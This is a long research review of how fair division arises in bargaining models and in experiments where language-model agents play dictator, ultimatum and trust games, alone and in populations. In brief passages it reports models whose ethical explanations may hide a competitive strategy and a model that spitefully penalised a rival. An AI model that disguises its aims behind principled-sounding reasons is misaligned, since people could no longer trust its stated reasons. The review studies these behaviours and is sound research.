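| Mix of 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| Mix of 1 and 9 | 38 |

With coarser or finer units, between 57 and 63 percent of starting points led to equal division. The most common alternatives were always the mixes of demands closest to half, so very unequal demands rarely lasted.

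The economist Peyton Young proved that if agents occasionally experiment with random demands, and do so rarely enough, the population spends almost all its time at the equal split in the very long run. Alexander and Skyrms doubt that this explains much, because the wait can be enormous. When a population mixes demands of 4 and 6, a third of the agents demand 6, but demanding 5 yields more than demanding 4 only if fewer than a fifth demand 6. To get below a fifth in a population of 10,000, 1,334 agents would have to switch from 6 to 5 at about the same time.

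### Copying one's neighbours

Populations settle on equal division far more reliably when agents play with their neighbours and copy them. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played with the eight around it and then copied the most successful. Everyone ended up demanding half in more than 99.5 percent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The only runs that ended differently started with fewer than 17 agents demanding half.

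The copying rule and the neighbourhood were varied separately to find out which was responsible for how often equal division won. With fixed neighbours, it won in about 9,970 of 10,000 runs under either of two copying rules. When agents got new random neighbours in each generation, it won in only about 6,800 to 7,000.

The difference arises at the edge of a group of agents that demand half. Agents behind the edge meet only each other and earn 5 from each of their eight neighbours, or 40 in total. An agent just outside the edge that demands 6 earns nothing from the three neighbours that demand 5, and at most 5 × 6 = 30 from the other five. Agents at the edge therefore copy the demand for half, and the group grows.

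These neighbours copy each other's strategies, whereas the Q-learners in a line kept a separate table for each neighbour. A successful way of dividing can therefore spread through the whole population. Each agent also makes the same demand of everyone, including new partners.

### When a meaningless marker becomes a class

An unequal split wastes so much in a single population because agents cannot tell who should demand 7 and who should demand 3. A visible marker solves this problem. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) describes models in which agents belong to one of two groups, here called yellow and green, and can make different demands of each group. If every yellow agent demands 7 from greens and every green agent demands 3 from yellows, they use all 10 units whenever a yellow meets a green. The equal split then loses its main advantage, because the unequal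 split is just as efficient.

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000), Axtell, Epstein and Young simulated 50 light and 50 dark agents that differed only in colour. Each agent remembered what earlier opponents of each colour had demanded. It usually chose the demand that would have earned the most against those past demands, but a fifth of the time it chose at random.

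Different random starts led to different outcomes. In one run, nearly all agents soon divided equally with one another. In another, agents divided equally within each colour, but after 225 periods the dark agents were demanding 70 percent from light agents, which accepted 30. In a third, the dark agents dominated the light agents in the same way and shared equally among themselves, but the light agents failed to agree with each other.

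A light agent that has learned to accept 30 percent has good reason to continue. If it remembers 20 dark opponents, asking for half is worthwhile only if more than 12 of them demanded less than 70 percent. Dark agents depart from their usual 70 in only about 13 percent of choices, or fewer than three in 20.

Axtell and colleagues show that equal division within and between the groups is the most likely state in the very long run, if memories are long and random choices are rare. But this may not matter on any realistic timescale. When they tried to measure how long classes last in small populations, with ten agents of each colour, the classes broke down too rarely to study. O'Connor reports that the two groups in this model reach equal division most often, but that classes also arise consistently.

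The class rule nearly meets the definition of a norm. Agents follow it with strangers, expect others to follow it, and lose the deal if they ask for more than it allows. But agents do not deliberately punish those who break it, and the rule is not fair. A test with new partners can therefore show that a population has a general rule for dividing resources without showing that the rule is fair.

Classes depend on markers that agents can recognise and cannot change. O'Connor describes work by Popa and colleagues in which agents could adopt the other group's marker. Agents with low payoffs switched, so the unequal rule collapsed. Unequal rules were also less likely to evolve when agents often misread the markers. In a population of programs, a name or version number could serve as a marker. An experimenter could test its effect by hiding or shuffling it.

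Unequal division can also be less stable when agents produce the resource together. Most bargaining models assume the 10 units already exist, but in Wagner's model agents first cooperate to obtain them. If an agent could earn 4 by working alone, greens would no longer work with yellows for a share of 3. This doesn't necessarily lead to equal shares, because everyone may end up working alone.

### Do reinforcement learners form classes?

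Axtell and colleagues' agents reason about what their opponents will do. Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, replaced them with reinforcement learners that learned only from the profits of their own demands. Each agent kept a score for each of three possible demands. After every game, it reduced all three scores by 5 percent, then added its latest profit to the score for the demand it had made. It chose demands with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), so a higher β made it choose the highest-scoring demand more often.

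Weisbuch confirmed that classes are stable among such learners. If one group started with a preference for the high demand and the other had no clear preference, the second group learned to give in. But when both groups started without a bias, classes never arose. He concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve existing discrimination but does not create it.

Weisbuch and Axtell and colleagues disagree about how classes begin, not whether they last. Weisbuch's result is reassuring only if learners start without a bias. Agents trained in separate populations may start with different habits, and a group used to demanding 7 could teach a neutral group to accept 3.

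Weisbuch also found that agents can get stuck without markers. All of them could settle on demanding 3, which isn't an equilibrium because any of them would have earned 7 by demanding 7. They stay there because they have almost stopped exploring. With the pie counted as 1, an agent that always gets 0.3 has a score of 0.3/0.05 = 6 for that demand, and its scores for the other two demands fade to zero. At a β of 2, it then tries another demand only about once in 80,000 choices.

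In the population without markers, the equal demand was the only common habit that remained when agents explored more, at β between about 0.3 and 0.57. Below that range, agents chose almost at random. The experiment with markers used a β of 2, so it doesn't show whether moderate exploration would also break up classes.

### Why a small group can lose out

A group can end up with the smaller share just because it is small. In a population of 10 greens and 90 yellows that meet at random, 91 percent of a green agent's partners are yellow, but only 10 percent of a yellow agent's partners are green. Each green therefore gets nine times as much practice with yellows as each yellow gets with greens, so greens adapt to yellows faster than yellows adapt to greens.

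Suppose that half of each group at first demands 7 from the other, a quarter demands 5 and a quarter demands 3. Demanding 3 earns 3, demanding 5 earns 2.5, and demanding 7 earns 1.75, so agents in both groups begin to move towards 3. If both groups learn at the same speed, the share that demands 7 soon falls below 40 percent in both. Demanding 5, half of the total, then earns more than demanding 3, and both groups settle on it.

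If greens learn nine times as fast as yellows, most greens will demand 3 before the yellows have changed much. Once more than five-sevenths of greens demand 3, yellows earn more by demanding 7 than 5. Yellows then learn to demand 7, which leaves greens no reason to demand more than 3.

O'Connor credits this result to Justin Bruner (2017) and calls it the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in biology where the slower-evolving species does better. The cultural effect can also favour the small group. If 60 percent of each group initially demanded 3, and the rest were divided equally between 5 and 7, demanding 7 would yield the most on average. Greens would learn this first, and the slower yellows would give in. O'Connor argues that real minorities are more likely to lose, because groups that are already disadvantaged are hurt more by a failed deal and so prefer safe, low demands.

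Other factors can also make one side adapt faster. In the model of academic authorship in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025), senior researchers who contribute more to a project lose more when a collaboration fails, so they are under more pressure to adapt, and the resulting rules can favour their junior partners. O'Connor also describes a model by Young in which the group with longer memories benefits because it changes its demands less often. By the same reasoning, a group of reinforcement learners with a lower learning rate could win a larger share by being slow to give in.

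Unequal bargaining power, such as a better fallback when a deal fails, has a similar effect, even when only some members of a group have the advantage. O'Connor reports simulations by LaCroix and O'Connor in which agents learned to make low demands of powerful individuals and then did so with everyone who shared their marker.

The evidence that group size has this effect among people is limited. O'Connor cites an experiment by Mohseni and colleagues in which smaller groups tended to end up with less. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found that majorities gain an advantage in coercive bargaining when conflict is high, so the effect depends on the game as well as on group size. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) argues that none of the usual defences of these models strongly supports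 using them to explain real discrimination.

That objection matters less for artificial agents, since they learn by rules like those in the models. A Q-learner with a separate table for each marker updates each table only when it meets an agent with that marker. An experimenter could test the explanation by lowering the minority's learning rate until both groups adapt equally fast. If learning speed is the cause, the minority's disadvantage should disappear.

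### Punishment can preserve almost any rule

In the demand game, a green agent that asks yellows for half already loses the deal, so nobody has to punish it. Punishment allows a population to keep many other rules, including ones that benefit nobody. For example, if a rule requires everyone to demand 3, each meeting wastes 4 units, and an agent that demands 7 instead gains 4. The agent does better to comply if it expects fines of more than 4. Fines of the same size could also keep agents from breaking a fair rule.

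But someone must be willing to accept a loss to impose these fines. O'Connor notes that researchers have proposed several explanations of why anyone would. In experiments with learning agents, agents are often rewarded for punishing, which avoids the problem.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learners that gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so it was hard for the agents to connect it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it also marked them as rule-breakers whom others could punish.

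The experimenters then added a rule against eating a harmless berry, and the agents' overall rewards rose further. The extra rule gave them more violations to punish, and so more practice at enforcement. Agents learned to comply with rules only after others had learned to enforce them, so this practice also helped them avoid the poison. Learners can therefore enforce an arbitrary rule and even benefit from it, but because the experimenters chose both rules, the result doesn't show that learners would invent one.

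In a study by Vinitsky and colleagues, each agent could see every punishment in the group and learned from this record which behaviour the others tended to punish. Each also had a built-in incentive to punish in line with the group. The agents developed shared patterns of punishment, but these helped the group only under some conditions.

An agent built like this judges behavior by what the group already punishes, so early accidents could have lasting effects. If the first agents punished in a population with markers happened to be greens that asked for half, other agents would learn to punish such greens too, and the greens themselves might do the same. Neither experiment tested how agents divide a sum, but they suggest that sanctions help a rule last without making it more likely to be fair.

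### How many fair agents does it take?

A population stuck with unequal shares can escape if enough agents keep demanding half, even while they earn less by doing so. In the mix of agents demanding 3 and agents demanding 7, about 17 percent of the population would have to do this. Beyond that point, demanding half earns more than 3, so other agents have a reason to do the same.

Fewer agents need to change to end a class rule when the poorer greens resist than when the richer yellows become generous. Yellows that demand 7 earn 7 from each green that gives in and nothing from a green that insists on 5, so they do better to demand 5 once more than 2/7 of greens (29 percent) insist on it. If yellows change first and demand only 5, a green gains by demanding 5 only when more than 60 percent of yellows have changed. However, greens that resist earn nothing from yellows until the yellows adapt.

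O'Connor similarly argues that in human societies, moral education or anti-bias training may have little effect on its own, because people in an unequal equilibrium still do best by complying. Many people must act differently before others have a reason to follow.

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, reach a related conclusion about the ultimatum game. They simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who kept their roles and tended to copy more successful members of their own side. Proposers offered either half or a tenth of the sum, and receivers demanded one of these amounts. They added AI agents either as proposers that always offered half or as receivers that always demanded it.

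The demanding receivers did far more for fairness than the generous proposers, and the payoffs explain why:

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Proposer offers half | 0.5 |
| Proposer offers a tenth | 0.9 × share of receivers that accept it |
| Receiver insists on half | 0.5 × share of proposers that offer half |
| Receiver accepts a tenth | The same, plus 0.1 × share of proposers that offer a tenth |

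Each demanding receiver makes low offers less profitable, and once more than 4/9 of receivers refuse them, low offers earn less than offers of half. Proposers who offer half don't make low offers less profitable, because a proposer's payoff doesn't depend on what other proposers do. They also give receivers no reason to be demanding, since a receiver that accepts anything gets half from them too.

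The researchers then tried AI proposers that could tell what each receiver would accept. These offered half to demanding receivers and a tenth to the others, so demanding receivers now earned more from the AI. With 100 human proposers who all make low offers, receivers earn more overall by being demanding once there are more than 25 of these AI proposers. AI that makes generous offers only to demanding receivers therefore promotes fairness more than AI that is generous to everyone.

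For people who almost always copy higher earners, Song and colleagues give much lower thresholds of 58 AI receivers or about eight of the discriminating proposers. These numbers look doubtful, because with 58 demanding AI receivers and 100 undemanding humans, a low offer still earns 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a fair one. Based on these payoffs, the threshold seems closer to 80 AI receivers.

When people pay little attention to payoffs, a single AI receiver is enough, mostly because of copying. People in the model imitate AI agents as readily as they imitate each other, while the AI agents never imitate anyone, so their behaviour can spread but can't die out.

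Across all the combinations of settings Song and colleagues tried with the simpler AI agents, about 88 percent ended almost entirely fair and about 10 percent mostly unfair. Partly fair populations were rare because they tend to move to one extreme. If proposers are fair but receivers accept anything, proposers gain by offering less. If receivers are demanding but proposers are stingy, nobody earns anything until one side changes.

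The method also favours extreme outcomes. Song and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Everyone on a side therefore uses the same strategy almost all the time. The 88 percent figure depends on the settings they chose, many of which had dozens of AI agents on each side, so it is not the probability that a real population would become fair.

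No people took part in the study, so how well its results apply to people depends on how well its assumptions describe them. Song and colleagues mention evidence that people often behave differently towards machines than towards other people. Nobody in the model can leave, but a real person who resents a program's refusal might avoid the program instead of making a better offer.

The AI agents' fixed behaviour is just as important. If the AI receivers learned from their own payoffs in these one-off games, they would come to accept low offers, as de Jong and colleagues' learners did when no fixed agents played with them.

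## Where does the fairness of language-model agents come from?

Q-learners start the ultimatum game with random values, so any habit of offering half must come from practice with their partners. A language model has already learned from human writing, including arguments about wages and inheritances and textbooks and papers on the ultimatum game. In post-training, developers also train it on examples and ratings of good answers, which favours behaviour that people find helpful and acceptable.

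A fair offer in the first round, before the agents have interacted, could come from attitudes to fairness across human writing, from published accounts of the game being played, or from post-training.

### What models offer

Experiments with GPT-3.5 in 2023 found a tendency towards fair splits. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight later models play the dictator game, using ten neutral versions of the instructions and running each one ten times. The models mostly split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. Models that didn't split it evenly usually gave away more than half, although Qwen often kept more than half.

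The model loses nothing by being generous, because the money is imaginary and the model has no use for it. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the model may be generous because it lacks self-interest, or because it relies on fairness as the safe answer.

Offers in the ultimatum game vary more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in one-shot games where players split 100 points. Seven models offered between 47 and 51 points on average, three offered 20 to 22, one offered 40 and one offered 60. Size does not explain the differences. The Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters all offered about half, but the one with 8 billion offered 22.

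*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. Anthropic's Claude models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, while the newest OpenAI models in the sample offered less. Most games lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, so some of the generous offers may have been strategic.

Affonso also found that models that cooperated more in social dilemmas did not demand less when they bargained with other models. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while average demands lay between 32 and 51 percent.

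It is unclear whether models become less fair when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The only reasoning-trained model in Bin Tareaf's sample made the lowest offers, 20 points on average, but it differs from the others in many other ways. Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning is more informative. In Affonso's data, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3 and 39.8 percent of cases, and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5 and 26.5 percent. But when Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. Reasoning can therefore change a model's behaviour drastically or hardly at all, though these comparisons measure cooperation rather than how models divide resources.

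### Generous proposers that accept too little

A population with a fairness norm needs responders that refuse unfair offers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with human players. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game, but as responders in the ultimatum game, GPT, Qwen and Llama would accept less than people would.

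A Gemma model in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) accepted almost any positive offer. The study estimated its aversion to being behind (alpha) at 0.454 and its aversion to being ahead (beta) at 0.542, whereas in people alpha is usually larger. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a beta above 0.5 is enough for a proposer to prefer an even split. But a responder with an alpha of 0.454 should refuse offers below about 24 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behavior. Gemma's aversion to being behind may be weaker than the study estimated.

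High offers combined with low demands look more like agreeableness than a fairness norm. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that models may concede too early in negotiations because post-training favors agreeable answers. The same tendency could make a model offer another player half of a sum but accept a tenth for itself.

However, agreeableness doesn't explain why some models punish unfairness towards others. In an experiment from *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model saw one player split 30 dollars with another. It could accept the split and keep a 10-dollar reward, or give up part of that reward to cancel the first player's earnings. Several models punished unfair splits about as often as people did. They may have been applying a rule about how others should behave, or giving the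 answer that seems right for an impartial judge.

Bin Tareaf's results show more directly whether a model applies the same standard as proposer and responder. He presented each responder with a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, so the test did not depend on the proposers' offers. Gemma-2 refused nearly all of them but offered only 22 points as a proposer, so two copies of it would hardly ever reach a deal. Qwen1.5 offered half but also refused nearly everything, and Qwen3-8B offered 22 and accepted everything. Mistral came closest to a single standard, with an average offer of 51 and an acceptance threshold of 50.

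### How easily the behaviour moves

A single word in the instructions can halve a model's generosity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the dictator game with three descriptions of the player:

| Description in the prompt | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
| "Generous decision maker" | 49.1% |
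| "Selfish decision maker" | 22.1% |

The word "generous" made little difference, so the model's default was already close to how it plays a generous character.

Instructions also affect whether models refuse offers. Albayaydh and Zhao report that in several earlier studies models refused low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, tested Llama-3.3-70B as a responder. It began accepting offers at about 30 points out of 100, but at 10 when the prompt described it as altruistic.

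These changes are in the expected direction, but personas do not always have the expected effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in five languages. They multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This does not change the incentives, but it changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if the prompt called them cooperative.

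The effect of the payoff scale also depended strongly on the prompt's language. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, so some of the difference may come from these contradictory instructions.

Wording matters in the dictator game too. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also tended to give a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude and DeepSeek stayed very close to an even split with every prompt, amount and unit.

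People's choices also depend on how they understand a game, as when the Orma likened one to a village collection, so sensitivity to context does not rule out a norm. Sensitivity to how a currency is spelled is harder to reconcile with one. Bin Tareaf tested the two separately in repeated games. Changing what the prompt told the agents, such as by giving them a new persona or a moral framing, significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while presenting the same information differently did so in 8 of 71. The agents were therefore sensitive mostly to content. In the one-shot ultimatum game, however, changes in presentation alone moved two models' average offers by almost half the sum being divided, although he ran each version only twice, with 50 games per run.

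### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but gave 328 of these features, which were most active in reasoning tasks, the values they had under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Doing the same with 328 candidate features chosen at random from outside the reasoning and intuitive groups lowered giving by only 0.6 points.

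They then combined the differences into a single adjustment to add to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. They tested it in other games, including the trust game, in which one player invests money with another, who decides how much to return. Average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the player's money when they pushed the activations in the generous direction, and fell to 2.8 percent when they pushed them in the selfish direction. The adjustment hardly affected answers to three short mathematical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model choose larger numbers.

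In the ultimatum game, adjusting the model in the generous direction raised both its offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A responder that had only become more generous would accept smaller offers. This suggests that the adjustment affects something closer to a standard of equal division, which the model uses as both proposer and responder.

Fan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from Llama-3.3-70B's activations whether the model would accept or refuse an offer. By shifting the activations along the direction the probe found, they could set the acceptance threshold anywhere between about 30 and 60 points, and at 60 the model refuses an even split.

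They call this direction altruism and treat acceptance as the altruistic choice, but a purely selfish responder also accepts low offers. The probe may therefore have found a general willingness to accept offers. Neither study can show where the model's fairness came from, because a feature that controls an offer could have formed at any stage of training.

### Recall or calculation?

A model may refuse an offer of 20 points because published experiments report that people do. Changing the payoffs can help show whether it is recalling those results or responding to the game itself. In one of Bin Tareaf's versions, a responder that refuses receives 40 points instead of nothing. If the model maximizes its points, it should refuse 37 and accept 45. If it reproduces the human pattern, it should accept anything above roughly a third of the sum. Offers between 30 and 40 therefore distinguish the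 two explanations.

The twelve models responded in six ways:

| When refusing pays 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Refuses up to 37 and accepts from 40 | 1 |
| Moves its threshold part of the way | 2 |
| Moves its threshold the wrong way | 2 |
| Leaves its threshold unchanged | 3 |
| Acquires a threshold, but near the human level | 1 |
| Shows no clear threshold | 3 |

Only the reasoning-trained model answered correctly. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of recall. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the new version it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it more. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

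These would be mistakes even for a responder that cares about fairness. If a responder has an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25, and the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, accepting 40 points has a utility of 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30, and refusing has a utility of 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 30. This responder, like a selfish one, should therefore refuse anything below 40, even though its threshold in the ordinary game is 25. The test can be used to identify models that fail to take the payoffs into account, but not to distinguish selfish responders from fair-minded ones. It also covers only small models, and the largest current ones may do much better.

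Two other findings make it plausible that models are recalling the game from their training data. Fan and colleagues found that the features most active while Llama-3.3-70B was deciding on an offer included some for game theory and, further down the list, some for descriptions of research experiments. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused more offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The study suggests that this may be because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are well represented in training data.

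### What each stage of training contributes

Researchers can separate the effects of human writing from those of post-training by comparing a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the finished version. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) made this comparison with OLMo-3 on moral choices with incentives. Incentives had a small effect on the base model's choices. Post-training made the model slightly more likely to choose the option that benefited it, even when nothing was at stake.

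We cannot assume that post-training makes a selfish model fair. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models favour cultural norms or individual preferences when the two conflict. Post-training moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms but Llama and Qwen towards preferences.

Neither study used a division game. Comparing how the base and finished versions of a model play the ultimatum game would give more direct evidence, but no such comparison seems to have been published for current models. It would also be difficult to run, because base models do not follow instructions. The experimenter would have to present the game to both versions as a text to continue, and the finished model may behave differently in that format than it normally does.

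Researchers can also test the influence of training by changing the text. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models further on either prosocial or antisocial material and then had them play the trust game. OLMo sent a stranger 2.3 dollars before this further training, 3.4 dollars after prosocial training, and 1.1 dollars after antisocial training.

This is good evidence that text alone can change how a model treats a stranger. But the antisocial version of OLMo expected slightly more money back than the prosocial one, 13.2 dollars compared with 12.6, while sending a third as much. If training had taught OLMo a norm in Bicchieri's sense, its behaviour should depend on what it expects of others.

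### When another model gets more

The closest test of inequity aversion in language models is the point-allocation game of Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*. Eight models chose between options that gave points to themselves and to another model. They could revise their choice after learning who was ahead, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen. One version had these options:

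| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Utility with alpha 0.5 and beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −6 | −2.25 |

An agent that strongly dislikes being behind might choose B over A, though with a beta of 0.25 it would need an alpha above 0.875. But no inequity-averse agent should choose C or D, because B gives it more points and a smaller lead. In this version, Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that lowered its own score and heavily penalised the other model, which is spite or competitiveness rather than a wish for equality.

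The prompts may have encouraged this, since they described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. The choices are also hard to interpret. In another version, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek consistently chose option B. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral's choices cooperative, but suggest that Claude's and DeepSeek's ethical explanations may hide a competitive strategy.

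The second number of points always went to another model. No experiment on language models seems to have added a condition in which the larger reward is visible but goes to nobody, like the empty cage in the capuchin experiment. If a model gave up points to reduce the other number just as often when it belonged to nobody as when it belonged to a peer, the model would be reacting to the larger number or to the language of competition. If it did so more often when a peer received the points, that would be evidence that it was reacting to the peer's advantage. The experiment would need an unfamiliar story, because accounts of the capuchin experiment are probably in the models' training data.

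### A disposition or a suitable answer?

These results allow two interpretations. One is that models may have absorbed a disposition to divide fairly from human culture, somewhat as people can pick up an aversion to inequality from someone else's judgements. The strongest evidence for this is that Zhang and colleagues' adjustment carried over from one game to several others and raised both offers and demands. Claude and DeepSeek also behaved consistently under different wordings, which supports the same interpretation.

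Alternatively, models may produce whatever answer suits the prompt. A model would then split evenly when acting as a helpful assistant, keep most of the money when acting as a "selfish decision maker", and refuse low offers when acting as a participant in a famous experiment. This would explain why Qwen3-32B refused offers at a human level when a different response would have suited the payoffs, and why several models offered far more or less than they would accept.

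The effect of personas does not show which of these interpretations is correct, since a fair-minded person can also play a miser when asked. A more informative test is to change the reasons for an equal split and see what a model does without a persona. For example, people who had bought their roles at auction divided the money roughly in line with what each side had paid. A model with a standard of fairness should adjust its offers similarly when told who paid what, even in an unfamiliar story, whereas a model that has only learned that half is the acceptable answer would keep offering half.

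## What happens to fairness when language-model agents interact as a population?

A language model that offers half in a single game may offer less when it plays many rounds with the same partner. Repeated interaction, cooperation and partner choice could each strengthen, preserve or erode the fairness that models start with. In experiments on populations of language-model agents, the models receive no further training, so the agents adapt only through the text they read, such as a record of earlier rounds, the strategies of successful agents or messages from a partner.

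### Ten rounds of the ultimatum game

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 pairs of agents played the ultimatum game for ten rounds in a simulator called Light Society. Each agent played a character based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, such as a married 60-year-old saleswoman in Andorra.

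Repeated play made the agents' offers less fair. Agents that played once offered an average of 41 out of 100, within the usual range for people. In the ten-round game, the average offer fell from 40 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. The rejection rate rose in the middle rounds, peaking at 19 percent in round 7, then fell to about 2 percent by the end.

Responders may have stopped refusing because too few rounds were left. If a responder is offered 30 and expects a refusal to raise later offers to 40, refusing loses it 30 now and gains it 10 in each later round. It needs more than three later rounds to come out ahead. In round 7, exactly three are left, so it would only break even. This explanation requires the agents to know when the game will end, as they did in another repeated game in the same simulator. Alternatively, responders may have come to treat low offers as normal. Hiding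 the number of rounds would help distinguish the two explanations.

The agents were imitating people of different ages, incomes and countries, so the falling offers may also partly reflect the model's predictions of how such people bargain.

In the other repeated game, a trust game, the same two agents played seven rounds. The sender had 10 dollars in each round, and the receiver got three times whatever the sender sent. The amounts sent and returned both rose steadily. Repetition thus made agents more cooperative in the trust game but made their splits less equal in the ultimatum game. Sending more in the trust game creates money that both agents can share, whereas a lower offer in the ultimatum game only moves money from the responder to the proposer.

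Other models build less trust. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models behaved like people at the start of a one-shot trust game. At the start of a repeated game, only Claude without a persona did, sending over 60 percent of its endowment. The models also repaid trust differently from people.

Part of the reason may be that the agents react only weakly to their partners. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), two agents each chose how much risk to take, and the average of their choices determined the outcome. The agents gave some weight to what their partner got, but showed no detectable reciprocity. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reports that older models with fixed neighbours also responded little to them, and often settled into a two-round cycle of their own making. A Q-learning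 responder can get an equal split only because the proposer reacts to its refusals, so repeated play should do less to produce equal splits among agents that barely react to each other.

A pull towards half can nevertheless survive bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargained over a price, and each side had its own discount factor, so delay was worse for the less patient one. The predictions below come from a game-theoretic model:

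| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |

The bargaining model predicted that an impatient buyer would get a quarter of the gain, but the buyer got half. When the buyer was the more patient side, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, it got 70.9 percent. The agents therefore responded to bargaining power, but less than the model predicts when the buyer is impatient. The near-equal split in that case could reflect a standard of equal division or a failure to work out how much a patient seller could demand.

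### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether populations learn to be generous. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a giving game. In each round, half of them were donors, and each recipient received twice what its donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its recipient to give anything back. But the donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, so agents could build a good reputation by being generous.

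After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that newer ones have since replaced. In a separate version, a donor could also pay to take away twice as much from the recipient:

| Model | Resources over ten generations | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
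|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | 0.06% | Resources rose further |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Changed little | 14.29% | Resources fell substantially |
| GPT-4o | Fell | 1.65% | Little change |

The Claude populations cooperated more over time in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50 and 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Interaction may therefore amplify small differences in initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

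The effect of punishment on Claude is also uncertain. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, and 0.06 percent of them is roughly four punishments. So few can hardly have raised resources by themselves. The threat of punishment might have raised them, or the difference could be chance.

Selection may not explain the rise either, because, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, new Claude agents might write more generous strategies whenever they revise old ones, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting with a neutral condition without selection.

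Interaction increased cooperation in some of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude populations, but their experiment is not evidence about fairness because they measured average resources, not how agents shared them. A population reaches the highest possible average, 30,720, if every donor gives away everything, but donors in the last round would then end with nothing and recipients with 61,440. Vallinder and Hughes ran each game twice, with the final roles reversed, so that this difference would not decide who survived.

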